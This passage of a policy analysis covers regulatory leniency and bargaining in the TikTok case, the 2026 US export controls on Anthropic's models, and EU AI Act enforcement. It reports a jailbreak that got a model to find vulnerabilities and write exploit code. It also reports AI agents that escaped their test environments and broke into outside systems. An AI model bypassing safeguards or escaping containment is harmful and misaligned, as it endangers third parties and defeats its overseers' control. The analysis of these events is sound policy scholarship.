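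Two days before the January 19 deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that the law did not violate the First Amendment. On January 20, his first day in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law until April 5. Three more orders, listed in the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, moved that date to December 16. Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026) counts five extensions in all, of 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days.

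Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their app stores at the deadline, and they did not restore it in response to an order that the president could cancel. The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so a later administration could have sued them. Both companies wrote to the Justice Department in February. Attorney General Pamela Bondi (2025) replied on February 11, in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for the period the order covered. Both companies restored TikTok two days later.

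The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) went further in letters of April 5, telling each recipient that it had "committed no violation of the Act". The department reasoned that the Act should be read so that it does not infringe the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. It repeated to Apple and Google that it was giving up its claims, but did not say this in the letters it sent that day to Amazon, Microsoft and several others. It also promised to intervene in lawsuits to protect the Attorney General's exclusive authority to enforce the Act. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters.

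In September 2025 Trump declared that a proposed joint venture counted as a "qualified divestiture", the statute's term for an acceptable sale. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) cited its majority of American investors, a board with security credentials and a ByteDance stake below 20 per cent. The deal closed in January 2026. According to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026), ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The investors who sued allege that ByteDance also still owns the algorithm that chooses what users see, and licensed it to the new company. The statute forbids an "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on that algorithm.

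The first order was forbearance towards the app stores and hosting companies, because the president could revoke it. The relinquishment letters were closer to an amnesty, since they were meant to give up the government's claims for good. They could not be waivers, because the statute let the president delay the ban only through the single extension. Attorney General Bondi relied on her authority to settle litigation, but there was none to settle, and neither company is known to have given anything in return. Courts have not decided whether the letters would bind a later Attorney General.

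Limited resources do not justify non-enforcement in the TikTok case, because the government had only a few large companies to watch, and Apple and Google had complied without any enforcement. The administration therefore had to rely on the president's foreign-affairs powers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls this a radical theory that would nullify Congress's foreign-affairs powers whenever the president found them inconvenient. The letters are hard to defend against that charge because Congress had already decided how much delay to allow.

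Dealings with ByteDance were closer to bargaining, with each short extension preserving the threat of a ban. The main concession was a sale, which the statute required, so the bargain passes the nexus test. But the threat was weak because the president had said he wanted to save TikTok. In the bargaining model, this makes N, the regulator's net gain from imposing the restriction, negative. If the investors are right about the algorithm, the government accepted partial compliance.

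They also allege that the deal rewarded the president's allies and that he rejected a lawful bid worth $6 billion more. The lawsuit lists political donations and business ties, which establish a motive but don't prove that this motive determined who the buyers would be. If it did, that part of the deal would be closer to bribery than to coercive bargaining.

### Leniency without a plaintiff, pressure without a judgment

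Two software engineers brought that case, *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (summarised by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), more than thirteen months after the first order. One owns shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, and the other in Facebook's parent, Meta. They argue that the deal reduced the value of TikTok's competitors. A former ByteDance employee who lost his job joined them later.

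The plaintiffs seem to have a strong case for an exception to *Heckler*. The statute required the Attorney General to investigate violations, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that the department took no public action to do so. The president had also openly adopted a policy of not enforcing the law at all. But in its motion to dismiss, the government mostly argues that shareholders cannot sue over harm to their companies and that these plaintiffs missed a 90-day limit. They filed 161 days after the September order but 42 days after the deal closed, so whether they missed the limit depends on which of these the court treats as the final decision. In July 2026 the court left the motion to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still pending in November.

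The objection about shareholders would not have applied to Alphabet or Meta, but neither is a party. Had Alphabet sued, it would have been challenging a policy that protected its own subsidiary, Google, from penalties. Other victims of leniency may not know they have been harmed. People who breathe a plant's extra pollution, or who might suffer from a dangerous AI model, each have a small or uncertain injury, and the firm that benefits from the leniency will not complain.

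A judge can review a regulator's leniency if the restriction is part of a court order. In 2019 TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, agreed to such an order over its collection of children's data. When the Justice Department asked to end the order in 2026, the judge said he would not do so merely because the department wanted it, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. The department had given him no information about why he should end it.

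Firms under pressure usually have standing to sue but may lack the time to litigate. Allison and colleagues give the example of Palantir, a software company that the Labor Department accused of discriminating against Asian job applicants. The department sought to cancel all of Palantir's federal contracts and bar it from new ones. Palantir denied the claim but settled for more than $1.6 million. The engineering company Bechtel and its subcontractor settled a case about a nuclear waste plant for $125 million, three weeks after the government announced that it would join the lawsuit. Without a judgment, nobody can tell whether either company settled because of the pressure or because the evidence was strong.

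The cases that do produce rulings come from unusual plaintiffs. Koontz died before the ruling, and his son, who took over the case, won nineteen years after Koontz applied for his permit. In *Vullo*, the insurers who faced the alleged threats settled, and the NRA, which the settlements hurt, sued.

A developer that the hypothetical authority barred for 30 days could sue, but the bar would probably end before a court ruled. A member of the public who learned that the authority had not acted on a bad test result would struggle to get a court to hear the case. Lawsuits reduce N, and the authority would face them mainly when it was strict. To avoid being sued, it could leave the finding unrecorded, either unconditionally or in exchange for a concession that the developer preferred to litigation.

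## The United States: export controls and the release of frontier models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic, an AI developer, to withdraw a frontier model from hundreds of millions of people. The company complied and negotiated, and got the model back on the market in less than three weeks. A customer sued over the order but never got a ruling.

No federal statute required Commerce to restrict a model that reached a stated level of danger, so this was not strictly a mandatory restriction. Commerce chose the trigger, the restriction and the terms for lifting it. Its officials therefore had more discretion than those of the hypothetical evaluation authority, who cannot bar a model without recording a finding against it.

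### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and at first let only selected partners use it. The White House responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, asking AI companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order also set an August deadline for federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing how well models can carry out cyberattacks (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

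The programme was voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limited only what that section authorised, so officials kept any powers they had under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce relied on export control law.

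### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that could help with a cyberattack. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

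Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans.

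Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that certain transactions now require a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the company must apply for a licence or stop the transactions. The bureau normally changes export rules by publishing a regulation that applies to every exporter.

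Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the letters are often a first step towards a public rule, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, and neither fits the order well. One is a regulation covering military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

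The other power, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four Members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had consulted and given public notice, as the Act requires before officials identify such a technology. They also asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged rival models by the same standard, and what would persuade him to lift the restriction.

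### Whether using a model is an export

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would probably qualify. But someone who uses Fable 5 never receives the weights, because Anthropic's computers run the model and send back the answer.

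The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is probably not a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because such access reveals nothing about how the technology works. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access.

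Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, they send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay counters that the deemed export rule excludes ordinary software's object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

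Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who criticised the government's TikTok letters, considers another legal theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software could therefore be an export to the user who receives it. This theory would support controls on dangerous answers. But to justify cutting foreigners off from every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, so the legal argument depends on the factual dispute about the safeguards.

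*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, filed on June 23, might have settled some of this in court. Legion makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It claimed "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm from losing Fable 5 (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). Commerce can still cite the same powers against another developer, which Legion's chief executive had said he feared.

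Anthropic had more at stake than Legion and probably had better evidence. But its spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic needed officials to restore its main product, so it had good reason to be polite to them.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one for Fable 5, and the government learned of their report.

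David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks argued that the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said the administration turned to export controls as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. More than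 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Anthropic's two posts do not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, so they do not directly answer Sacks's most damaging allegation. Anthropic has better evidence than the government about the danger itself. Although Anthropic is an interested party, anyone with access to the rival models can repeat its comparison, while the government has published no technical findings.

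The comparison shows only that this jailbreak added little. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. A deeper jailbreak could therefore do more harm with Fable 5 than with GPT-5.5, which gives officials a reason to worry more about Fable 5.

Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a small bypass would reach only harmless ones. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

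The jailbreak explains the order poorly, because an American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign spy. A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to chosen partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would better explain the restriction on Mythos 5 and the reference to military intelligence.

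### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the export controls were revenge for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department. In February the department had demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, which kept its products out of defence work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when Commerce imposed the export controls in June.

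The designation rested on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. According to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026), she found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the majority's view that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

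One designation therefore remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the other, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the September ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Neither case was about the export order. Lin's finding shows that some officials were willing to punish Anthropic, which makes a hostile motive at Commerce more plausible but does not establish one. Commerce's later conduct is evidence against such a motive, because an agency seeking revenge would be unlikely to negotiate almost daily and restore both models within three weeks.

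### What Anthropic promised

On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, although it had stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the models, since they could vet 100 institutions but not the public.

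On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, his letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models"
- tell the government about any malicious activity

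*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep these promises or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list the same day. It promised to give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, to warn quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to work on a shared voluntary industry standard. It also offered staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation on pre-release testing, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals. People outside the talks cannot tell which items officials demanded.

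The tests of entitlement, nexus and proportion give different answers for different promises:

| Promise | Was a restriction due? | Does it address the harm? | Is it proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix security risks in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed | Yes, directly | Probably, though the new classifier blocks more harmless requests |
| Report malicious activity | Disputed | Yes | Probably |
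| Cooperate on releasing these two models | Disputed | Yes for testing, less clearly for choosing customers | Unclear, because the terms are vague |
| Cooperate on releasing future models | No | Yes, but for models nobody has faulted | Doubtful, because it has no stated end |
| Provide staff and computing power | Disputed; Anthropic may simply have offered | Yes, if testers use them on these risks | Unknown, because the amount is secret |

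Entitlement is the hardest question to settle for the two existing models. If a broad jailbreak had exposed Mythos 5's abilities to the public and Anthropic had refused to act, officials would have had good reason to intervene even if they wanted nothing from the company. The published evidence is of something much smaller. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. If the danger lay in what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers, restricting one model while leaving the others on sale achieved very little.

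Officials could answer that Anthropic had refused to cooperate and that its underlying model was more capable. Either reason could justify treating the company differently, but Lutnick gave neither in the June 12 letter. Without a stated standard, a rival could not tell whether its own model was at risk.

The security fix, a new classifier that Anthropic trained, easily passes the nexus test. It blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programmers more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was harmless, the classifier disrupts their work for almost no gain in safety.

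The promise about future models comes closest to coercive bargaining. Commerce had no evident right to demand a say in future releases, and the executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. After June 30, if Anthropic declined to cooperate over its next model, it risked losing the two it was already selling. Anthropic was then the only company that faced a penalty for not cooperating with the voluntary programme.

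Anthropic probably gave up little by making the promise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors found unacceptably dangerous. In the bargaining model's terms, F was enormous and k was small, so a deal was easy to reach. None of the published promises resembles the payment that officials obtained from Nvidia for its chip licences.

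### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model openly. Instead, on June 26, the day Commerce first eased the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had asked it to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

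Commerce had not issued OpenAI an order, so the company had nothing to appeal. Whether the request was coercive depends on what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress regards the Anthropic order as an implicit threat to every frontier developer. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after that order, so the company had good reason to take it seriously.

But OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to officials choosing the customers. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

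Altman's distinction matters for nexus. A short delay can give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool, and giving a power company or a bank early access serves that purpose. But a list of approved customers also lets officials reward their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's campaign a new model before an election and withholds it from the other party's. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but nobody could check a secret list.

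### A secret framework and a public promise

At the start of August, the administration finished the framework required by the June order. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 but would not describe the contents. The White House had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. These questions are fair, but Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view.

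Officials may have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them. That does not justify hiding which models the framework covers or how long a review may take. If those limits are secret, a developer outside the White House's meetings cannot plan around them, and the public cannot tell whether officials are keeping to them.

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, which calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to four layers of control:

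1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The two-page document creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed its flexibility and noted that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that broke a public promise. But Cato objected that the document lists the companies' duties but sets no limits on the government. The document does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a developer from sanctions, or whether officials may respond to a bad one with export controls.

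This is a serious gap, because a vague promise can increase an official's discretion without creating any trigger. Before September, an official who wanted to restrict a model had to point to something dangerous about it. Now the official can also argue that the developer's controls were not robust, as the developer has agreed they should be. A precise standard would better protect the public and the developer. The companies also choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute counts this as an advantage over government licensing, but an auditor that depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient.

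### Who does the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department. The secretary who imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic therefore also heads the department that employs the testers. The department has commercial aims as well as security ones. When it eased the controls in June, its spokesman, Benno Kass, spoke of keeping America "the global leader in AI" while protecting security. Testers might feel pressure to find fault with a model the secretary wants to restrict, or to clear one he wants to promote.

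CAISI's reported verdict on Fable 5 shows why its independence matters. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the June fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

Lutnick may have relied on someone else's judgment. Baran reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about jailbreaks. CAISI might also have been answering a narrower question. A published test report, with its date and methods, would help settle this.

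Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power creates a different problem, because accepting it would make CAISI more dependent on a company whose models it has to judge. The help could also make the tests better, since testing a frontier model is expensive and developers know their models best. These weaknesses in the arrangement do not show that CAISI has changed a result to please anyone.

A second tester outside the department's control would be a useful check. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But in September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold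 models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a reasonable argument for a short head start, because a model that can find vulnerabilities can find them in government networks. It does not justify denying the institute access until after a model's release, when its findings can no longer affect the decision to release it.

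Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use that model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost access to every new model.

In October the administration dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House. Because the restriction was only a request, officials did not have to publish a reason for making or withdrawing it.

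## The European Union: the AI Office's choice of when to act

AI developers in the European Union can read their duties in a statute, the AI Act of 2024, whereas Anthropic learned what the American government required of it from a private letter. But developers cannot tell from the Act when officials will respond to a breach. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for the most advanced ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and has been able to investigate and fine companies since August 2, 2026.

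Under the Act, a provider is a company that brings one of these models to market. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises providers' duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

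### "Shall" for firms, "may" for the Commission

The Act sets out the Commission's powers in four articles: *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines.

| Power | What officials may do | What officials must do | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (91) | Ask for documents and anything else they need to assess compliance | State the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines | "Shall supply" the information |
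| Evaluation (92) | Test the model, appoint outside experts, ask for access, including source code | Consult a board of member states first; give reasons for requesting access | "Shall" provide the access |
| Measures (93) | Ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model; make its commitments binding | Act only where "necessary and appropriate" | Comply or risk a fine under Article 101 |
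| Fines (101) | Fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Hear the provider first; weigh the gravity and duration of the breach | Pay, unless the EU's Court of Justice cancels the fine |

Officials may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before they request information, access or measures. They never have to.

The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawing or recalling a model is the harshest measure, yet it only has to be necessary and appropriate. No test result obliges the Commission to take a model off the market, so these articles contain no mandatory restriction on release. The Commission can still forbear, by taking no action against a provider that it knows has broken its duties.

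The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The paper gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the higher ceiling to every offence it lists.

Under Article 93, if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the procedure in competition law, where the *Alrosa* ruling lets the Commission accept more than it could have imposed. The requirement that commitments address a systemic risk acts as a nexus test, so a developer could not use the procedure to trade a new European data centre for leniency. The article does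 not cover what a developer might offer informally.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds rules of procedure. The Commission "may" open proceedings that could lead to a fine. If it then finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision, but it can reopen them if the company breaks its commitments. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. None of the four articles mentions such an interim ban, so a developer might argue that the Commission had no authority to create one by regulation.

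The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. An information request, or even an invitation to a dialogue, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years in total. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission invited the developer to a dialogue in August 2031, it could impose a fine as late as August 2036. A developer on good terms with the AI Office can therefore remain exposed to a fine for a decade, and has the same reason to keep officials happy as any other firm that depends on forbearance.

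### A year of duties without penalties

Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission's inaction during that year was not forbearance, because it could not yet impose penalties. Providers of models already on the market by August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office spent the year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meant to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in Europe, describes the Office's approach as very cooperative. But according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an official complained in March that larger providers, unlike some smaller ones, had been hesitant to share information, including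 the training-data summary that the Act already required.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned a stopgap in which independent scientists would alert the AI Office to systemic risks during the year. But when the Commission announced the end of that year in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it mentioned that the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, so the panel probably did little to fill the gap.

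Access to models also depended on developers' goodwill. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, said such access would become mandatory, where necessary, in August.

### What a company gains by signing the code

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

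Companies that sign the code are treated more gently in three ways. In guidelines quoted by EUbusiness, the Commission promised that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the code. According to Christoph, the guidelines also say that signatories will receive increased trust, while other companies should expect more frequent and more detailed information requests. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

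The Commission is using the prospect of heavier scrutiny to get providers to sign the code, which it cannot order them to do. This resembles coercive bargaining, but it is easy to defend. The code covers the same duties as the Act, which satisfies the nexus test, and a regulator has good reason to ask more questions of a provider that has told it less. The practice would be harder to justify if the Commission overlooked a provider's breach because the provider had signed. A signature is weak evidence of compliance, since most of the relevant providers had already signed when the official complained about the larger ones.

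### The requests of August 24

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, whose work for providers puts him in a good position to know, gives this date. Mondaq's date of August 29 cannot be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on August 26. That error may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about enforcing the Act, published on the weekend of August 29 and 30 and quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

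On the wording of the Act, the August requests were binding, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. As Mondaq explains, separate rules for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises let a company decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for simple requests.

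One set of requests, on safety, covered how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen put the number of companies at about ten for safety and about twenty for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, so the figure of more than 30 that some earlier accounts give for copyright alone is more likely to be the total.

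Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Cooperation therefore seems to have spared some companies a formal request. However, she confirmed in October that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, along with some Chinese companies.

### The hacking incidents

In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* reports that the Commission asked both companies how many such incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European businesses, and how they had changed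 their risk assessments since. The Commission received their replies on November 24.

News reports have gone further than the formal procedure. In mid-October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

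The Commission would face two legal doubts if it went ahead. The Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points out that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, which supports that view. The break-ins also happened before August 2, when companies already had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them. The four articles don't settle whether it may now fine them for that period. An official who wanted to avoid a fight could cite either doubt without admitting to leniency.

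### Dialogue or early penalties

A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. On its website, the Commission calls dialogue "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

One reason to start with dialogue is that developers know far more about their models than officials do. Virkkunen has said that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them well takes a lot of expertise and time. The AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and a long court case over one fine would keep some of them from other work. Officials can also make mistakes. The technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for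 proportionate enforcement and stronger rights of defence in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). Under the final rules, a company may get as little as 21 days and no more than 50 pages plus annexes to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, which isn't much for a dispute about how a frontier model behaves.

Researchers and civil-society groups disagreed with this approach in an open letter to the Commission before enforcement began. According to CERNAI, a research centre whose director signed it, the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament. They asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations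 behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks just because nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

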